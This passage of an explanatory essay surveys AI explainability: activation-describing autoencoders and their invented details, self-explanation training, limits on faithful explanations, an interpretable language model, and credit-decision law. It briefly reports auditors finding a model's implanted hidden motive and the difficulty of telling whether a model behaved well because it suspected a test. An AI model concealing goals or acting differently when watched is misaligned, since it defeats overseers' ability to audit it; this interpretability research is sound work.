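A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. Untrained copies write nonsense when given activations, so the researchers first train them on summaries of the text the model was reading. This brings the measure to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

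This training needs no human explanations of activations, which nobody could write. But it rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor, not for being true. The two copies could develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

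The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before it wrote the second line, and the line ended in "rabbit". In the description, they changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house".

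Adding "mouse" to the description might have just made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit concerned the reward, not the choice of number, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice.

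### Invented details

Many specific claims in these descriptions are false. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description of the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which do not appear in the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked claims from four verbalisers that Anthropic had released. For each one, the text the model had read contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that a person's real name was coming, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

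The 75% figure probably overstates the problem, because a true description of a plan would also count as unsupported. For example, the rabbit wasn't in the text when the description first mentioned it. But the invented names and quotations are plainly wrong, and they show a flaw in the training, since a wrong name can help the reconstructor almost as much as the right one if it indicates what kind of text the model is reading. When Lek and colleagues trained verbalisers themselves, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved.

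The descriptions were still informative. Another language model, given only the descriptions, picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

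Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in the descriptions by having a language model check them and reward the true ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so Bazzani and Mossing added it only in a short final phase.

Accurate claims about the text still might not explain the model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed a Qwen model 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. They then had a judge try to identify the cause from the description alone. The judge's success improved early in training but not afterwards, and none of the attempted improvements to the method clearly helped. The activations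 may contain little information about what the model would have done if the input had been different.

*Would this change your answer?* supports the same conclusion. An AI agent had to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that read activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. Ana could similarly read a description that mentioned "debt" and "refusal" without learning whether they were connected.

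These methods have done better at finding things a model doesn't mention. Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model with an implanted hidden motive. The auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the writer as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. *Would this change your answer?* gives less weight to such cases, because Claude could guess the causes from an account of the behaviour alone.

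### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can also train a model on explanations that experiments have already checked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to answer three kinds of question about the original: what inputs activate a particular feature inside it, what happens if an activation from another input replaces the original one, and whether its answer would change without a hint. They obtained the correct answers by running the experiments or using existing interpretability tools, and left the original model unchanged.

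For the last two kinds of question, these are the shares of explanations of a Qwen model that were exactly right:

| Question | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Llama trained to explain Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens without the hint? | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| What happens if an activation is replaced? | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |

Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it did so in about half. After training, it explained itself better than Llama did, which Li and colleagues attribute to privileged access.

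Part of this advantage may come from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. In the test on internal features, an older Llama model described a newer one about as well as the newer one described itself. The two probably represent information in similar ways, which would let the older model interpret the newer one's activations.

*Would this change your answer?* used more varied data to train models to predict whether changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. To produce the data, an AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, a Gemma model misread a short piece of code that used the names "max" and "min". It made the mistake only once in 30 responses after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". The training also improved predictions about planted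 hints and unfamiliar kinds of conversation.

This time, however, the models showed no sign of privileged access. A Qwen model and a Llama model each learned to predict itself and the other, and each did equally well on both. They also came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task, but did not clearly beat it. The trained models may simply have learned what tends to influence language models, which an outside observer could also learn.

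Li and colleagues advise checking self-explanations against experiments when the stakes are high. For the misread code, an investigation cost only about $1 to $2, and anyone who doubts the explanation can rename the variables and rerun the prompt. It is much harder to check whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Researchers can make the scenario more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but they can't observe the suspicion.

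## Can an explanation be completely faithful and still easy to understand?

Cynthia Rudin made a general argument against post-hoc explanation in 2019. If an explanation matched the model on every input, she argued, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation that doesn't always match the model is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person concerned usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

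Rudin concludes that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should build a readable model in the first place. One of her proposals is that nobody should use a black box for such a decision if a readable model performs as well. Her best-known evidence comes from predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, was about as accurate as a list of rules that predicts an arrest for three groups:

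- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one.

The evidence is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age and prior offences. For images, where a single pixel has no such meaning, Rudin points to classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes. These can be hard to follow too, as was the classifier with 202 prototypes. Nobody has found a short list of rules that translates text or writes code as well as a language model does.

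The first half of Rudin's dilemma is also less damaging than it sounds, because an explanation that matches a model's output on every input can still be much easier to read than the model. The loan formula, for example, is easier to read than the two-neuron network. Rudin could answer that the bank should then replace the network with the formula. That is good advice for the bank, but an auditor may still have to explain decisions the network has already made. It therefore matters how much simpler than the model a perfectly faithful explanation can be.

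### Measuring simplicity by program length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Let *f* be the model, *g* an explanation that also turns inputs into outputs, and *K*(*g*) the Kolmogorov complexity of *g*. The explanation error is then

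*ε*(*k*) = lowest error of any *g* with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k*

This is the lowest error an explanation of at most *k* bits can have. Raising the limit never raises the error, because every explanation that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one. The error reaches zero when *k* reaches *K*(*f*), because the model's shortest program then fits.

Rao's central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If an explanation *g* matched the model *f* on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for *g* would then also compute *f*, so *f* couldn't be more complex than *g*. The theorem follows almost directly from defining complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program, and it restates Rudin's dilemma in those terms.

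*K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest equivalent program, which may be far shorter than the model as its developers wrote it. For example, a network with many parameters may have learned modular arithmetic, which one line of code can also do. The theorem allows a perfect explanation of that network's behaviour to be one line long. But no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a developer usually can't find out how short a perfect explanation could be.

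The theorem also doesn't measure how many inputs an explanation gets wrong. Suppose the bank has a million customers and secretly approves 100 of them whatever their score. If their customer numbers follow no pattern, a program needs nearly 1,500 extra bits to list them. The loan formula is now significantly simpler than the bank's model, so it must be wrong somewhere, but it is right about at least 99.99% of customers. Rao also derives a minimum size for the error, but only for the worst error on any input. For a yes-or-no decision, the worst error is the same whether the explanation is wrong about one customer or half of them.

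Rao tries to count the errors in one case, a function with random yes-or-no outputs. Such a function has no pattern, so its shortest program is essentially a table of all its outputs. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could list the first three quarters of the outputs and give the rest whichever answer is more common among them. It would then be wrong on at most half of the last quarter, or an eighth of the inputs. The counting argument behind the theorem does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. But trained models are useful because they have picked up patterns, so results about random functions are a poor guide to them.

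Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The central theorem doesn't establish this by itself, since an error about one customer in ten thousand might be negligible. That would depend on who those customers were. If they were relatives of the bank's directors, a regulator would want to know about them most.

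### Simpler explanations of smaller regions

A local explanation only has to be accurate on some of the inputs. Rao shows that for any budget, the best explanation of a neighbourhood is at least as accurate there as the best global explanation is in its worst case, because the global explanation can also be used to explain the neighbourhood.

Rao goes further for models whose output changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs. Within a distance *r* of an input, the output can't differ from its value there by more than *L* × *r*. If the reader can tolerate an error of that size, a single number describes the output across the whole neighbourhood. Rao claims that short explanations exist for larger neighbourhoods too, because a short program can find the small region an input belongs to and return that region's value. But the program would also have to contain those values,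 or a way to calculate them, so the argument works only for small neighbourhoods.

Brief explanations of this kind may be of little use. The model refuses every applicant with Ana's debt, one missed payment and an income below 59, so the word "refused" is a completely faithful description of its decisions in that neighbourhood. Anyone can understand it, but it doesn't give Ana a reason.

### Explanation length and performance

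A language model can respond to the same input in many ways, so a complete explanation has to cover how likely each response is. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation of a model's response to an input *completely faithful* if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Leaving out a logarithmic term and a constant, they prove that

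−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of the explanation ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

- *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to output *y* for input *x*. Its negative logarithm, the log perplexity, is low if the model considers *y* likely.
- The length of the explanation is in bits.
- *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*.

The proof uses the explanation to encode *y*. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every output, then give likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes. An output with a probability of 1/8, for example, needs a code of about 3 bits. The explanation and the code for *y* are enough to produce *y*, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it.

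Suzuki and Wang then average both sides over the inputs the model receives in use and the outputs it should give. A model that performs well has a low average log perplexity, so if the right outputs are complex, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a "quadrilemma" because it's impossible to have a complex task, good performance, complete faithfulness and an understandable explanation all at once. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations are always incomplete.

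Whether the inequality supports this advice depends on how long an explanation it requires. It never requires one much longer than the output, because a program can always produce *y* by containing a copy of it, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is never much greater than the length of *y*. Ana's refusal takes one bit to express, so the inequality barely constrains the length of its explanation. For a one-page answer from a language model, the inequality requires at most a page, which most people can read.

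Often it requires even less. If a question has many good answers, an excellent model gives each of them a low probability, and the log perplexity alone may be as large as the complexity of *y*. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the limit on length disappears if one replaces complexity with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the right output is on average. They show that the two can differ with a task whose only correct output is a long string without any pattern, so the entropy is zero but the complexity is high. A complete explanation of a perfect model for this task would have to contain the whole string, but "the model always gives the following output" is still easy to understand.

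This reasoning has more force when applied to many answers at once, which Suzuki and Wang don't do. Suppose a model reliably answers a million unrelated factual questions, though real language models store far more facts than that. If each question has about 1,000 equally plausible answers, specifying each answer takes about 10 bits, so a complete global explanation needs about 10 million bits, or some 300,000 words of plain text. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, this would take about 22 hours to read, and few people could remember it all.

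But an explanation this long can still be understandable. An encyclopedia is also too long to memorise, yet people know how to look things up in it. The hard part of explaining a language model is probably how it combines what it has learned.

### Short explanations that are hard to understand

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A long explanation can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, but they answer this objection by noting that a short program can then produce it. For example, the digits "01" repeated a million times are easy to grasp, and a short program can print them.

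A short explanation can be completely faithful and still leave its reader with little understanding. Imagine a lender that starts with an applicant's income in thousands, halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The lender repeats this until it reaches 1, and approves the loan if the number of steps is even. Anyone can apply this rule. An income of 26 takes 10 steps, 27 takes 111, and 28 takes 18, so the lender approves the applicants with incomes of 26 and 28 but refuses the one with 27. The refused applicant could check the decision but would struggle to see any pattern in the lender's decisions.

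Program length also doesn't account for what the reader already knows. Defining a term once and reusing it can shorten a program, but participants in Lage and colleagues' study were slower when rules relied on separately defined terms. The two theorems therefore concern the shortest faithful explanation, which may not be the easiest one for people to use.

### When an omission becomes a falsehood

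Some philosophers of science would reject the second half of Rudin's dilemma, because good scientific explanations are often false in places. The ideal gas law explains why halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure, but it treats the molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Catherine Elgin calls such useful departures from the truth "felicitous falsehoods". Michael Strevens argues that they can even be informative, because treating the molecules as having no size conveys that their size makes no difference to the result. In 2022, Will Fleisher applied this kind of reasoning to AI, defending the simplified models used in post-hoc explanation as idealisations.

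On Strevens's account, an explanation can omit a factor that makes no difference to what is being explained. Suppose the bank leaves out missed payments and tells applicants, "Your score is your income minus twice your debt." This omission is harmless for applicant 7, who has an income of 70, a debt of 20 and no missed payments. The sentence gives the correct score of 30 and correctly predicts what would happen if applicant 7's income or debt changed. For Ana, the same sentence gives a score of 26, which would mean an approval, but the bank refused her, so the omission makes the explanation false in her case.

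The sentence could also mislead applicant 7. If they took it for the whole rule, they might miss a payment without expecting any consequences, and their score would fall to 15. The bank could prevent this by adding "as long as you have no missed payments".

This account doesn't justify the surrogates that left out race, even though they had high fidelity, because race affected the decisions they were meant to explain.

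The philosophers' reply shows that an explanation can be wrong in places and still be good. Rudin's practical concern remains, because nobody can say where a simplification fails without first finding out, and for a large black box this may be impossible. Using a readable model avoids the problem if it is just as accurate.

### Language models built to be interpretable

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to apply Rudin's advice to language models. Their model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters. Rudin welcomes the fact that many different models fit the same data, but Madsen and colleagues see this as a difficulty because even a faithful explanation may depend on which of those models training happened to produce. They therefore chose the terms of the explanation before training and made the model use them.

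Under one definition, an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, *agreement*, is that its scores correctly predict what happens when someone changes the things the scores refer to. The second, *validity*, is that training has prepared the model for those changes. Tests that delete words from an ordinary language model's input often violate validity.

Steerling learns to fill in tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. Masking a word to test whether it mattered therefore gives Steerling the kind of input it was trained on.

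To achieve agreement, Madsen and colleagues changed the last stage of the network. An ordinary language model uses its final activations to calculate a score for every token it could produce. In Steerling, a layer of concepts comes between the activations and the scores, so that

score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept's contribution to a token's score is the concept's strength at that point in the text multiplied by a fixed number for that token. Removing a concept from the sum changes the score by exactly the amount given in the explanation.

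To create the named concepts, a language model tagged 44 million passages, a program grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups. This produced 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Another model then marked which concepts occurred in each passage of Steerling's training data. Steerling also has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which learn to represent what the named ones miss.

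To test the names, Madsen and colleagues showed eight people lists of words typical of 34 concepts. They rated how well possible names fitted each list, from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automated names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50, while names of similar but different concepts averaged at most 2.72. The automated names therefore seem reasonable, but this test compared them with the annotated text, not with what Steerling does. In a separate test, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept favoured in Steerling, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

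An explanation can agree exactly with the model and still mislead readers by giving a concept the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly state how much the concept contributed to a score, but readers wouldn't learn that gender was involved.

Changing a concept's strength should also steer what the model writes. After the main stage of training, Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2:

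| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Strengthening a concept brought it into the text slightly more than asking for it did, but made the writing much worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to training Steerling without such interventions. By their own definition, this is a failure of validity. They added a steering phase to a later stage of training.

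The loss in performance appears moderate. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Since those models also differed in their data and design, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the loss from adding the layer did not grow with scale. This comparison somewhat favors the larger models, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the smallest models perform worse than they otherwise would.

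Concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's scores, and the remainder accounts for about 12%. But the 88% includes the unnamed concepts, so a reader could understand only part of it. Madsen and colleagues could have reached 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because removing it in a trial reduced the model's performance too much.

More importantly, the concept layer explains only the last step of the calculation. It can show that "academic and commercial publishing" raised the score of a particular word, but not how the rest of the network identified publishing as relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Similarly, the bank could use an opaque network to rate every applicant's reliability from 0 to 100, then approve everyone rated 60 or more. Ana could check the last step perfectly,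 but she wouldn't know how the bank had arrived at her rating.

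## Does a good explanation depend on who asks and why?

If Ana only wants to check that the bank applied its cut-off correctly, an explanation of the last step is enough. If she wants a better rating next year, it is nearly useless. Other readers have other needs:

| Reader | What they need to do | What would harm them most |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Correct the record, contest the decision or qualify next time | A false reason, or advice that doesn't work |
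| Doctor | Decide whether to follow a prediction about a patient | An explanation that makes a wrong prediction look sound |
| Developer | Find and repair faults in the model | An explanation that points to the wrong fault |
| Auditor | Find out whether the model breaks a rule | An omission that hides a forbidden factor |

Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the doctor to trust the diagnosis on the wrong grounds. It could also lead a developer to overlook a misleading feature and try to fix something else instead.

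The same flaw can be harmless to one reader and serious for another. Suppose the bank publishes its loan formula but leaves out the condition on debt, so that every missed payment seems to lower the score by 15 points. If Ana plans to earn more, she can use the formula to work out correctly that she needs an income of 59. If she plans to reduce her debt to 10, the formula gives her a score of 15, and she may abandon a plan that would have worked. A credit officer deciding whether to follow the model on applicant 7, who has no missed payments, gets the right score. But a developer looking for sudden jumps in the score would overlook the largest one, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the bank refuses applicants 5 and 10.

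We therefore can't judge how good an explanation this formula is until we know what someone will use it for. In lending, the law partly settles that purpose by giving applicants rights that an explanation has to serve.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after relying on an automated assessment of her credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for her score, Dun & Bradstreet sent her one that showed excellent credit, according to Langenbucher and Bauer in *Explaining Credit Scores*. It refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

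The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed a phone customer's right to this information, but the court enforcing the ruling didn't know what the company should provide. A court-appointed expert had proposed a long list, including the scoring formula, the customer's value for each feature and a list of other people scored by the same rules. Much of this would be more useful to an auditor than to the customer.

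In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22, that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court states that "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not concise and intelligible enough. Langenbucher and Bauer add that a detailed account of every step would not be enough either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far changes in her data would have led to a different result.

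The bank could follow this suggestion by telling Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 59. But she wouldn't learn from this that the bank had also used her debt and her missed payment. A single counterfactual therefore seems not to meet the Court's main requirement, that people can understand which of their data the company used and how.

The CJEU did not accept trade secrets as a general reason to refuse an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Austrian court to decide the customer's case.

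Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that the ruling helps consumers. On their reading, it denies customers the formula because they couldn't understand it, even though an expert could simplify it for them, audit it or use it in a lawsuit. The objection has force because the person who receives an explanation may not be the one who uses it most. A customer's lawyer may need a formula that the customer can't understand.

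### Principal reasons in American law

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is implemented by Regulation B. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct errors.

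The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. In the commentary's two examples, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, taken either among people who scored at or slightly above the passing score or among all applicants.

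We can try both methods on Ana, taking applicants 8 and 10 as the people who only just passed:

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 50 | −24 | −15 |
| Average of applicants 8 and 10 | 32.5 | −7 | 0 |
| Ana's shortfall | None | 17 | 15 |
| Average of all ten applicants | 51.5 | −21.8 | −7.5 |
| Ana's shortfall | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

The main reason is debt by the first method and missed payments by the second. If the bank also counted applicant 7, who scores 30, among those who only just passed, missed payments would be the main reason by both methods. The bank could defend any of these notices.

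Lenders now have less official guidance on complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for the lenders to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if it doesn't give the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew both in 2025.

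Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, whatever the lender intended. The rule kept the duty to give notices and the ban on treating people differently. In October, two organisations sued over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

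From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A full list of her data would help Ana find a misrecorded debt, but it wouldn't show which items had mattered to the decision.

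### How one bank's method picks the reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for writing these notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. For example, several measures of credit history can form one factor.
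2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares, up to a fixed number of reasons.

Two of the choices here can change the notice, and one is the reference profile the applicant is compared with. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports a reference close to the cut-off. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and the commentary's first example uses people who only just passed. A reference close to the cut-off also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, rather than where they fell short of a very strong applicant.

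For Ana, changing the reference from the typical applicant to applicant 8 changes the second of two reasons:

| Reference | Reference's score | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Two reasons named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 40 | −10 | −11.5 | −7.5 | Debt, income |
| Applicant 8 | 26 | +20 | −27.5 | −7.5 | Debt, missed payments |

A notice that cites Ana's income as a reason for her rejection is odd when the bank has approved someone with an income of 30. Yet choosing a reference near the cut-off doesn't completely determine what the notice contains. Applicant 10 scores 25 and, like Ana, has missed one payment, so comparing her with applicant 10 would attribute nothing to her missed payment.

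The other choice is how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems, where a higher score means a greater risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor in the combination 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

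Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail lenders. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would count as contributing to it.

The disagreement is about whether a factor is a "principal" reason because of its share of responsibility for the low score or because of the difference that correcting it would make. The Shapley method fits the first meaning, and the aim of helping applicants correct errors supports the second. The commentary doesn't specify which meaning applies, and Shanklin and colleagues propose no replacement rule. A lender could avoid some of the trouble in the first step by grouping factors that interact. If the bank treated Ana's debt and missed payment as one factor, that factor would account for 19 of the 29 points between her and the typical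 applicant. But the notice would then have to describe the combination clearly, because Ana would learn very little from "your borrowing record".

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *Article 86*, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. Systems that evaluate creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the industry body Leaseurope notes, so the article could apply to Ana's bank.

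The right in Article 86 exists only where no other EU law already provides it. If the bank's refusal were fully automated, Ana would probably rely on the GDPR instead. Article 86 could matter more if a credit officer made the decision with the model's help. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the CJEU's ruling on the phone contract should guide the interpretation of Article 86 too. BEUC wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to an authority.

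The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that this regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) does not include Article 86 among the postponed provisions. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the remaining provisions that the omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

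Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The Act will also not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Ana may therefore be unable to use Article 86 until then, or even afterwards if the bank keeps its old model unchanged.

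### Do explanations improve decisions?

Ana needs an explanation of a decision someone else has made. A doctor or a fraud analyst still has a decision to make, so a good explanation should improve that decision. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two experiments that tested whether explanations do so.

In the first, professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. The analysts saw a model's score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved their decisions. Few explanation methods have had an application-grounded test like this one.

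In the second experiment, participants matched a summary to the right article, as a simpler substitute for matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Highlights from general-purpose explanation methods made participants more confident, and most who saw the highlights believed they helped, but these participants made significantly worse decisions. In one example, SHAP did not visibly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that set the right article apart.

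The researchers designed highlights for the task that marked similar passages in the two texts. People did better with these highlights than with either the general-purpose explanations or the model's scores alone, although the highlights didn't explain the model.

People can make worse decisions by accepting a model's mistakes or by rejecting its correct answers. There is evidence for the first. A 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, cited by Chen and Talwalkar, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the first two apartment-price experiments, seeing the formula had a similar effect on people's estimates for the overpriced apartment.

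An average improvement can hide this problem. Suppose doctors use a model to make a yes-or-no diagnosis, so a doctor who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. Explanations raise the share of correct predictions that the doctors accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong predictions they accept from 40% to 60%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the doctors' accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. If it is right only half the time, their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. The doctors have become more willing to agree with the model without getting better at recognising its mistakes. Studies should therefore report acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions separately, because the same explanations could lower accuracy at a hospital whose patients are harder to diagnose.

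### Who decides what the explanation is for?

If a faithful explanation has to make a definite claim about the model, someone must choose that claim. To choose it, Shanklin and colleagues look to the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes of disclosure. On this view, the bank can't decide what to put in Ana's notice just by finding the best explanation method in general.

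The danger is that a company will choose whichever purpose for an explanation suits it, much as it can cherry-pick counterfactuals. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that scoring companies have a motive to do this because an honest explanation could reveal faults in their models or expose the companies to lawsuits.

For example, a bank that wanted to hide its penalty for missed payments could compare Ana with the typical applicant and name her debt and income. Or it could tell her only about the income of 59. Both statements are true, and the bank could justify either by citing a published method.

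But this misuses the view that an explanation's quality depends on its purpose, because the purpose that counts should be the reader's. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that people's other rights often determine what an explanation has to contain. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used. By this standard, the bank has to mention Ana's missed payment, because a mistake in that entry could have led it to deny her the loan.

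Rights can't settle every detail, such as which approved applicant to use as the reference. Langenbucher and Bauer therefore propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that could inspect the model, produce standardised explanations and send them to people on request. This would make it harder to select flattering explanations and would keep trade secrets out of public view. But standardised explanations can't be tailored to whether Ana would rather earn more or pay off debt. The intermediary could partly solve this by also running the model on changes that applicants propose.

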